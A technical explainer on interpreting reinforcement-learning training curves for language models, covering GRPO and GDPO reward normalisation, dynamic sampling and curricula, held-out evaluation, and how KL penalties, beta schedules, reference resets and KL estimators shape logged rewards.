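Suppose four rollouts all solve a problem, and one of them loses 0.02 for being slightly too long. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. If the fourth rollout had been wrong and earned 0, the mean would have been 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.5, but the advantages would have been the same. The equal task rewards cancel when the mean is subtracted, as they do on prompts that no rollout solves, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty.

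The penalty lowers the group's average reward by only 0.005, but the update discourages a correct solution as strongly as it would a wrong one. This becomes more common as training succeeds, because every rollout is correct on more prompts and only the shaping terms differ.

The team can measure each term's share of the update from the same log. Counting the task reward as a term with its own weight, and writing $R$ for the total, a term's share within one group is

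$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{cov}(w_k s_k,\, R)}{\text{var}(R)}$$

The shares add up to 100%. In the group above, the length penalty's share is 100% and accuracy's is zero. Shares can also be negative. Suppose the format weight is 0.5, and one rollout is correct but badly formatted while three are wrong but well formatted. The totals are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Accuracy's share is 200% and format's is −100%, because the format bonus cancels half of the correct answer's lead.

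Averaging these shares over the groups that have any spread gives a second breakdown, which can look very different from the first. For example, a policy with an accuracy of 0.30 might always solve 30% of the prompts and never solve the rest. Accuracy then doesn't vary within any group, so format and length determine the entire update. Format's role also shrinks as compliance rises. If every rollout has a 40% chance of complying, practically every group of 16 contains both compliant and non-compliant responses, but at 98% only about 28% of groups do.

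The metric `frac_reward_zero_std` misses part of this problem because it counts only groups whose total rewards are all equal, which leaves out the group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. To measure how often correctness provides no signal, developers can count the groups whose correctness rewards are all equal.

Removing or changing the divisor reduces the inflation. In TRL, the `scale_rewards` setting can turn off the division or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With no division, the four advantages in the example shrink to +0.005 and −0.015. With a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.5, they are +0.01 and −0.03. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared group and batch normalisation when training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a strict length limit. Accuracy on the AIME competition set kept falling under group normalisation. Under batch normalisation,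 it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher with roughly the same number of tokens.

### Normalising each reward separately

The *GDPO* paper addresses a related loss of information. With two rollouts, GRPO assigns the same advantages to total rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2), even though the better rollout satisfies one requirement in the first case and both in the second.

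GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. If a group has two rollouts, and one earns both rewards while the other earns neither, the first gets +0.71 from each reward and the second gets −0.71, so their sums are +1.41 and −1.41. If the rollouts differ on only one reward, the sums are +0.71 and −0.71. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the scale steady as developers add rewards. The weights multiply the normalised rewards, so a weight of 0.5 halves a term's contribution wherever that term varies.

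Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO separates some groups whose totals are all equal, but this holds only if the rewards have different weights. In their example, three rollouts have rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one requirement and (0, 0, 1) for the other, which add up to (1, 1, 1). The second reward is 1 minus the first, so with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel and their formulas also give zero.

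The first experiment trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for format. GRPO and GDPO each had five runs of 100 steps. On a public tool-calling benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, up from 17.9% before training. Its format compliance was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format compliance.

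Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% format compliance, possibly because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. When rollouts tie on correctness, dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges their format differences, which may be how the model learned the format in this task. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The maths experiment is the one with the 4,000-token bonus. The table gives AIME accuracy for all three models in that experiment, with each model's share of overlong responses in brackets.

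| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on AIME for all three models, but every trained model scored lower than it had before training. The training curves show the two rewards conflicting. With either method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but it recovered further under GDPO and began to decline again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

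Liu and colleagues write that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. Their length results support this, since GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 combinations of model and maths benchmark. The accuracy results are more mixed: the smallest model did better with GDPO on all five benchmarks, but across the two larger models GDPO won five comparisons, lost four and tied one. In a coding experiment with three rewards, the two methods' average share of tests passed differed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile.

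GDPO also doesn't fix the problem of the 0.02 penalty. On a prompt that every rollout solves, it produces the same advantages as GRPO, and on mixed groups it can make matters worse. Take four rollouts, two correct and two wrong, where one of the correct ones loses 0.02 for length:

| Rollout | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no penalty | 1.00 | +0.88 | +1.37 |
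| Correct, 0.02 penalty | 0.98 | +0.85 | −0.63 |
| Wrong, no penalty | 0 | −0.87 | −0.37 |
| Wrong, no penalty | 0 | −0.87 | −0.37 |

GDPO gives the slightly long correct answer a lower advantage than the wrong ones, because normalising each reward separately scales the penalty's spread of 0.02 up to match the spread in correctness. The paper's maths runs don't have this problem because both rewards are either 0 or 1. A developer who uses GDPO with a finely graded penalty should give the penalty a much smaller weight or a minimum size.

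TRL offers GDPO through the setting `normalize_then_sum`, but by default it still adds the raw rewards before normalizing. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used GDPO to train a model that queries a search engine. The curves for the separate terms matter more under GDPO, because the update no longer compares sums of raw rewards.

### When the batch moves the average

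All of these calculations assume that the batches are comparable from step to step. Many training recipes change which prompts enter the average.

DAPO, a widely copied recipe from 2025, includes dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and draws new ones until the batch is full. Prompts with such uniform results are common. In *DLER*, which uses the same technique, nearly half of the prompts had no successes in 16 rollouts at the start of training, mostly because the responses exceeded the length limit. Later in training, close to 40% had all 16 rollouts succeed.

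Suppose that half the prompts score zero at first and the rest average 0.4. Later, 40% score 1, 10% score zero and the remaining half average 0.5. The average over all the prompts rises from 0.20 to 0.65, but after filtering it rises only from 0.40 to 0.50. If a team switches the filter on during the run, the curve will also jump at that step, upwards early in training and downwards later.

The filter's criterion also affects which groups remain. nano-verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running DAPO, gives options for filtering by accuracy or by several versions of the reward. Filtering by accuracy removes the group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, but filtering by total reward keeps it, and group normalisation then turns the 0.02 difference into a full-sized update. The example settings generate responses for 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512, so the code already has the results needed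 to log accuracy before filtering. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, TRL didn't support dynamic sampling as of version 1.10.

TRL does support another of DAPO's filters, which drops truncated responses from the loss. Hugging Face says these responses are excluded from the loss and the entropy metric, but does not say whether they are excluded from the reward averages. The reward curve may therefore include responses that have no effect on the update.

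A curriculum, which moves from easier to harder prompts, can even make the curve fall while the policy improves. Say the policy solves 80% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and the share of easy prompts in each batch falls from 80% to 20%. Average accuracy drops from 0.68 to 0.32 with no change in the policy. If the policy also improves by ten points on both kinds of prompt, the average still drops, to 0.42. Logging accuracy separately for each difficulty level and combining the levels with fixed weights removes this effect. Dynamic sampling needs the same precaution. *DLER* points out that it creates an implicit curriculum by admitting harder prompts as the policy begins to solve them.

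Sampling temperature changes the responses without changing the model's weights. It divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If a solution depends on ten two-way choices and the policy gets each one right 95% of the time at temperature 1, it succeeds on about 60% of attempts. At temperature 0.6, it gets each choice right 99.3% of the time and succeeds on about 93% of attempts. When the wrong choice is the more likely one, lowering the temperature reduces the success rate instead. Any change in temperature during a run should therefore be marked on the plot, as should any difference between training and test settings. TRL samples at temperature 1 by default, while the *GDPO* paper tested its models at 0.6.

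### A fixed set of held-out prompts

The simplest protection against all of these effects is a fixed set of prompts kept out of training. At regular intervals, the team samples responses to the whole set with the same temperature, token limit and answer extractor, and scores them with the task reward alone. Filters, curricula and weights then cannot change the average directly.

This takes some setup in TRL. Evaluation is off by default, and the default response limit of 256 tokens would cut off many worked solutions. When a developer turns evaluation on, TRL records the same metrics as in training, including the weighted total, but the line to plot is the average of the correctness function alone. In libraries that follow verl's naming, the equivalent is the validation accuracy under `val-core`, which PSRL lists separately from the score and the shaped reward.

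The set also has to be large enough to detect the change. Suppose accuracy rises from 30% to 32% because the policy newly solves 6% of the prompts and stops solving another 4%. With one response per prompt, the set needs about 1,000 prompts for the two-point gain to be twice its standard error. If the team drew a fresh set for each measurement, it would need about 4,300 prompts each time.

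## Reading a curve that contains a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes during training even when the prompts, filters and reward weights stay fixed, because it depends on the policy itself. A length penalty subtracts the same amount for a given response at step 10 and at step 1,000, whereas a KL penalty subtracts more once the policy has become more likely to write that response. The net reward (task reward minus KL penalty) can therefore fall while the policy gets better at the task.

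### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, let $\pi_0$ be the reference model and $r(y)$ the reward for response $y$. Training with the penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. With it, the best policy is a reweighted copy of the reference model:

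$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one response's reward is higher than another's by beta, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e$, or about 2.72. A large beta therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small beta concentrates it on the responses with the highest reward.

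The proof is short. Writing the KL divergence as an average log-ratio gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$, so

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect $\beta\log Z$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The net reward therefore reaches its maximum, $\beta\log Z$, when the policy equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same argument, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* applies the same formula one token at a time to value a partly written response.

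The last equation also shows that a net curve plots a fixed ceiling minus beta times the policy's distance from $\pi^*$. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* calls the net reward the ultimate objective of RLHF training and advises that it "should keep going up". This is a sound check on the optimiser, because a rising net curve means the policy is approaching $\pi^*$. But $\pi^*$ is a compromise between doing well on the task and staying close to the reference model, so the curve is weak evidence about accuracy.

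Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reweighting as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence in favour of each response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces the same distribution as sampling from the reference model and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, similarly treat both prompting and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as ways to condition a pre-trained model.

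### One prompt at two settings of beta

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. At a beta of 0.5, the reweighting multiplies the probability of correct answers by $e^2$, or 7.39, which gives

$$Z = 0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8 = 2.28$$

The best policy is correct $1.48/2.28$ of the time, or about 65%, and the highest net reward is $0.5 \times \ln 2.28 = 0.41$.

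The table shows the value the net curve would have at other levels of accuracy. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Accuracy | KL from the reference model | Net reward, beta 0.5 | Net reward, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.61 | 0.195 | 0.84 |

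At a beta of 0.5, a model that is always right gets a net reward of 0.195, slightly less than the untrained model's 0.20. The net reward curve would rise until accuracy reached 65%, then fall as accuracy continued to 100%. At a beta of 0.1, the best policy is correct more than 99.9% of the time and gets a net reward of 0.84.

In the first case, going past 65% does not increase the net reward, so an optimiser that follows the net reward should stop there. The fall appears when a team scores a more accurate checkpoint, perhaps from a run with a smaller beta, under the larger penalty. It can also appear if the code estimates the penalty's gradient incorrectly.

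These figures are for a policy that keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct responses, which gives the lowest KL divergence for a given accuracy. A policy that always writes one particular correct response has a higher divergence. If the reference model writes that response once in 10,000 attempts, the KL divergence is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the net reward is then 0.08, even though accuracy is 100%, the same as in the row with a net reward of 0.84. Korbak and colleagues call this narrowing "distribution collapse" and argue that preventing it is the penalty's main purpose.

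### When the curve levels off

With a beta of 0.5, the task reward, the KL divergence and the net reward in the example all level off when accuracy reaches 65%. Raising accuracy to 80% would add 0.15 to the task reward but 0.18 to the penalty, so the net reward would fall. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do, since the same model trained with a beta of 0.1 would approach 100%.

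For rewards of 0 and 1, the curve reaches this plateau when the odds of a correct answer have grown by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, the most the penalty allows. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplying them by 7.39 gives 1.85, an accuracy of 65%. With the same beta, a prompt that the reference model solves only 1% of the time can reach an accuracy of about 7%. Training can therefore seem to have had no effect on hard prompts when the penalty is limiting their accuracy.

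A team can use the rule to predict where a run should level off. It samples many responses to each prompt from the reference model, calculates the starting odds for each prompt, multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$ and averages the resulting accuracies. A run that levels off near the prediction has probably reached the balance point. One that stops well below it has an optimisation problem or needs more steps.

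In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 124-million-parameter model to continue stories with positive sentiment, using a classifier as the reward. They compared the trained policies with an estimate of the best reward attainable at each level of KL divergence, which they made by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, the policies were still well short of the estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate would have required too many samples, because the reference model too rarely produces the responses that dominate $\pi^*$.

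The prediction is only approximate in practice. One network handles every prompt, so it may be unable to match $\pi^*$ on all of them. GRPO also changes the balance between the task reward and the penalty, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation but keeps the penalty in the loss, where it isn't divided. At 65% accuracy the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the division roughly doubles the relative weight of the task reward.

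With a reward model there is a rough guide but no simple rule for the odds. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's RLHF experiments that reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, which their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain. Doubling the gain in reward then takes four times the divergence, and so four times the penalty. The net reward peaks where the penalty is half the gain. A plateau with a penalty far below that level suggests that something other than the penalty stopped the run. The guide fails when the reward is close to its maximum, as in the example with a beta of 0.1, where the penalty is only a fifth of the gain.

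The most direct way to test whether the penalty is limiting the task reward is to restart from the plateau with a smaller beta. In the example, halving beta to 0.25 would let accuracy climb from 65% to 93%. If the task reward doesn't change, the penalty probably wasn't limiting it.

### Comparing runs with different betas

The same policy gets a different net reward under each beta. The policy with 65% accuracy gets 0.41 at a beta of 0.5 and 0.60 at a beta of 0.1. A worse policy, with 50% accuracy, gets 0.48 at a beta of 0.1, which is more than any policy can reach at a beta of 0.5. A team that chose beta by comparing net reward curves would therefore tend to choose the smallest value it tried.

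The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the reward, because the formula for $\pi^*$ contains only the ratio $r/\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving beta. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses. Their beta of 0.1 for news summaries is therefore not comparable with a beta of 0.1 used with a verifier that gives rewards of 0 or 1.

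Beta, the KL coefficient, has to be chosen using a score that excludes the penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, compared coefficients using human ratings of the trained models. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

In some tasks the penalty is part of the goal, so the net reward deserves more attention. In the story tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, human labellers judged only the style of each continuation, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. A policy with a high style score but a very large divergence would have failed to do the latter. For a maths problem with a reliable verifier, staying close to the reference model has no such value in itself.

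For either kind of task, the team should plot beta alongside the separate curves for the task reward and the KL divergence.

### Jumps that come from the training procedure

A training program can change beta or the reference model during a run. Either change shifts the net curve immediately, before the policy has learned anything from the change.

**Adaptive beta.** Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted beta after every batch:

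$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

Beta grows when the divergence is above the target, which pulls the policy back, and shrinks when the divergence is below it. Clipping limits each change in beta to 2%. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 for cheerful ones.

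Changes of 2% per update compound quickly. Suppose the target is 10 nats, the policy's divergence is 20 nats, the task score is 3.0 and beta is 0.05, so the net reward is 2.0. After 35 updates beta has doubled, and the net reward is 1.0 even if the responses haven't changed. The opposite happens at the start of a run, when the divergence is near zero and the controller keeps lowering beta. The policy can then drift with little penalty and overshoot the target, after which the penalty rises.

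*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with adaptive KL control and an initial beta of 0.05, in which the reward began to drop midway. The paper says this happened because the policy had moved far from the starting model and the KL term dominated the reward. If the plot shows only the reward model's score, as a companion plot in the paper does, the policy's score fell when the penalty pulled it back. If the plot shows the reward after subtracting the penalty, a growing penalty could have caused the same drop even if the score didn't fall.

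Under adaptive control, a flat KL curve shows mainly that the controller works, so the beta curve is more informative. At the balance point between task reward and KL penalty, beta equals the extra task reward that one more nat of divergence would add. If the divergence is steady at 10 nats while beta slowly falls, further drift adds less and less task reward.

**Scheduled beta.** Some developers lower beta on a fixed timetable. If the team in the example halves beta when accuracy reaches 65%, the net reward jumps from 0.41 to 0.53 in one step. Only the later climb, from 0.53 to 0.62 as accuracy rises to 93%, reflects learning.

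**Reference resets.** The table follows the same prompt through one reset, in which the current policy replaces the reference model. Beta is 0.5 throughout.

| Stage | Accuracy | KL from the current reference | KL from the starting model | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reset | 65% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Just after the reset | 65% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| After further training | 93% | 0.23 | 1.27 | 0.82 |

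The jump from 0.41 to 0.65 comes entirely from resetting the reference model, which removes the accumulated penalty without changing the policy. The later rise reflects a real change in the policy, because the penalty now lets the odds grow by another factor of 7.39. By the end, the dashboard shows half the divergence it showed before the reset, although the policy is almost three times as far from the starting model as it was then. A team that uses resets should save the original checkpoint and keep logging the divergence from it.

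Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general result that $k$ stages at one beta lead to the same best policy as a single run at $\beta/k$ with the original reference, if training converges between resets. The table's final accuracy of 93% is also the best accuracy for a single run at a beta of 0.25. The policy with that accuracy would have a net reward of 0.62 in the single run and 0.82 after the reset, so net rewards are no more comparable across resets than across betas.

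When the KL penalty is in the loss, as in standard GRPO, resetting the reference model changes the KL curve and the logged loss but does not directly change the reward curve. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model this way to summarise Reddit posts, with a reset every few hundred steps. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The plotted reward contained no penalty, so those rises were real increases in the reward model's score.

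The same study checked the equivalence between resets and a weaker penalty. At step 1,200, a run with resets and a beta of 0.3 had roughly the same training reward as one with a fixed reference and a beta of 0.06. However, a separate, larger reward model gave the run with resets a significantly higher score. Lowering beta on a matching schedule, without resets, also beat a constant beta but did not match the resets. Two runs with the same best policy in theory, and similar training curves, can therefore differ in quality. (The developers of ProRL, a recipe for very long runs, had introduced resets for a different reason, to stop the KL term from dominating the reward.)

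### Why the divergence grows with response length

The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* explains. If the policy differs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 5 nats for a 500-token response and 20 for a 2,000-token response. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty rises from 0.25 to 1.0. A policy that learns to write longer solutions can thus lose 0.75 of net reward without drifting any further at each token. In this example, the KL penalty also acts as a length penalty of 0.0005 per token.

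Averaging the KL over tokens removes the effect of response length, but it can also hide real drift. Suppose responses grow from 1,000 tokens to 4,000 while the average KL per token falls from 0.010 to 0.005 nats. The per-token curve falls, but the divergence of the whole response doubles from 10 nats to 20.

A per-token average also doesn't show where the drift occurs. A 1,000-token response with 2 nats of KL at each of five tokens and almost none elsewhere has the same average as one with 0.01 nats at every token. In the first response, the policy may have switched to a different method at a few decision points, while the second may reflect only a slight change of style. A histogram of per-token values, or a log of the largest ones, distinguishes the two cases.

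When response lengths vary, the per-token KL also depends on how it is averaged. If a 100-token response and a 1,900-token response each have a total KL of 10 nats, pooling all the tokens gives 0.01 nats per token, while averaging within each response first and then across the two gives 0.053.

For the same reason, a limit on total KL divergence rarely transfers between tasks. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because large divergences had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used a 10-nat target for 24-token continuations, or about 0.4 nats per token. Over a 10,000-token solution, the same target would be 0.001 nats per token.

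In TRL's PPO trainer, the logged penalty is beta times the KL summed over the tokens of each response, so it grows with response length. The trainer also logs `policy/approxkl_avg`, which measures the divergence between consecutive versions of the policy and is easy to mistake for drift from the reference model. It can stay tiny at every step while the total drift, logged as `objective/kl`, becomes large.

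### Reading the curves together

The table lists the patterns the three curves can form when the total contains only the task reward and a KL penalty. It uses the divergence summed over each response. If the total contains other terms, the team should remove them first.

| Task reward | KL | Net reward | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | The policy gains more reward than it pays for drift | Accuracy or an independent score on held-out prompts |
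| Up | Up | Down | The penalty is growing faster than the reward, because beta rose, responses got longer or the policy passed the balance point | The beta log and response length, then held-out accuracy, which may favour the later checkpoint |
| Up | Flat | Up | The policy is finding better responses at the same distance, or a controller is holding the divergence at its target | The beta log, and whether the prompts got easier |
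| Up | Flat | Down | Beta rose, or the total contains another term | The beta log, then the sum of all terms |
| Flat | Up | Up | Beta fell, or the total contains another term | The beta log, then the sum of all terms |
| Flat | Up | Down | The policy is drifting without any gain, perhaps towards longer or more repetitive text | Response length, per-token KL and a sample of responses |
| Flat | Flat | Up or down | Beta changed, or the total contains another term | The beta log, then the sum of all terms |
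| Flat | Drops to zero | Jumps up | The program replaced the reference model | The divergence from the original checkpoint |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Reward and penalty are in balance, the task reward is at its maximum, or learning has stopped | The predicted plateau, then a short run with a smaller beta |
| Down | Down | Up or down | The penalty is pulling the policy back towards the reference model | The beta log, and whether the divergence had overshot its target |

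In a run with a beta of zero, task reward and net reward are equal. Such runs are now common. In *Lecture 10* of the course based on his RLHF textbook, Lambert says that recent training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave out the KL penalty. His own group found that a small penalty made collapse less severe in agents that work in a computer terminal but lowered their reward, and its final recipe has no penalty either.

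Lambert says the divergence is still worth logging in these runs because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. His example is a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with beta at zero. Over about a million episodes, the verifier's reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. Because the objective had no penalty, a balance between reward and penalty cannot explain why the KL curve levelled off, so any explanation has to come from the reward, the data or the optimiser.

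## Where the KL penalty is applied and how it is estimated

Two runs with a KL penalty and the same beta can train differently, because a trainer can subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, and can estimate the divergence with different formulas. Some combinations of placement and formula don't hold the policy near the reference model at all.

### In the reward or in the loss

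PPO for RLHF usually puts the KL penalty in the reward, while standard GRPO puts it in the loss. The optimiser treats a penalty in the reward as a constant, like the rest of the score, but differentiates the estimated divergence directly when the penalty is in the loss.

Suppose two policies each solve 60% of their problems, and each has drifted 10 nats from its reference model. With a beta of 0.02, the logged reward is 0.4 if the penalty is subtracted from the reward and 0.6 if it is added to the loss. If the drift then doubles while accuracy stays the same, the first logged reward falls to 0.2 and the second stays at 0.6.

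The algorithm's name isn't enough to determine where the KL penalty is applied, because some libraries let developers move it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) lists the settings that put the penalty in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

### Two estimates of one divergence

The log-ratio of the sampled token, used in the examples so far, is an estimator called k1. The other common one is k3. If $u = \pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, then

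$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

In the earlier example, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Here, A and B are the two possible next tokens.

| Sampled token | u | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| B | 5 | −1.609 | 2.391 |
| Average under the policy | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Both estimators average to the true divergence, 0.368, because the extra term in k3, $u - 1$, averages to zero under the policy. On a single sample, k1 is negative whenever the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does, but k3 can't be negative because $u - 1$ is never smaller than $\log u$.

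k3 is much less noisy than k1 while the policy is close to the reference model. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.55, the true divergence is 0.005. One k1 sample then has a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the quantity it estimates, while one k3 sample has a standard deviation of 0.0007. Noise alone can therefore push a k1 curve below zero early in a run. k3's advantage shrinks as the policy drifts from the reference model, and when the probability of A reaches 0.9, the two estimators are about equally noisy.

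### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that an estimator can be right on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction when a trainer differentiates it. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples. Changing the policy changes the estimate for each sample, and it also changes how often each sample appears. The full gradient needs both parts:

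$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat{k}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{k}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is either estimator. A penalty in the loss gives only the first part, because automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the sampling, while a penalty in the reward gives only the second.

The simplest failure is k1 in the loss. The reference model is frozen, so only $\log\pi(y)$ contributes to the gradient:

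$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k_1\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The logged KL is correct on average, but the penalty adds only noise to the update, however large beta is.

The same calculation works for the other combinations. The table gives the average slope of the penalty with respect to A's probability, before multiplying by beta. A positive number means training pulls A's probability back towards 0.5, and a negative number means training pushes it further away.

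| Penalty | Policy gives A 0.55 | Policy gives A 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.201 | 2.20 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.201 | 2.20 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.202 | 4.44 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.001 | −2.25 |

Only k1 in the reward matches the true gradient. With k3 in the reward, the penalty is largest on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. In this example, the penalty is 2.391 for B and only 0.143 for A, so the update makes B even less likely. The gradient is biased in general, although its direction isn't always reversed for other starting probabilities.

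When k3 is in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, its average gradient differs from that of the KL divergence it estimates. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice it is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, and describe the resulting regularisation as incidental. (They call this the "reverse" divergence, while Shah and colleagues use that word for the original one.) Multiplying the $u - 1$ term by any constant leaves the average of k3 unchanged but multiplies its average gradient in the loss by that constant. Two trainers could therefore log the same average KL for the same policy while one pulled it towards the reference model ten times as strongly.

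Swapping the divergence also changes the best policy. For the earlier prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time, with a beta of 0.1, the best policy is correct more than 99.9% of the time under the true KL penalty and about 92% of the time under the swapped one. The second figure is lower because the swapped divergence grows without limit as the policy stops giving answers that the reference model would give. This calculation treats the response as a single choice between right and wrong and ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Still, the rule that predicts a plateau from the starting odds doesn't apply when k3 is in the loss.

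A third estimator, k2, is half the squared log-ratio. In the loss, it gives a biased value but a correct gradient for a single choice, the reverse of k1.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with beta at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five fresh rollouts per prompt at every step and subtracted the average of the other four rewards from each reward, without dividing by a standard deviation.

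| Configuration | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of beta for Qwen, and at all but 0.1 for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

In the stable runs with k1 in the loss, the model performed about as well as one trained without a penalty, as the derivation predicts. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the unstable runs.

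They then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of maths problems and, as out-of-domain tests, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At a beta of 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on all of them. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6.21% on maths and 19.06% on science, where a rise from 40% to 47.6% would count as 19%. For Llama, it was 15.94% on maths and 3.65% on science. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical advice, recommends k1 in the reward partly because of a large out-of-domain margin in earlier studies, but in these experiments the margin was large only for Qwen.

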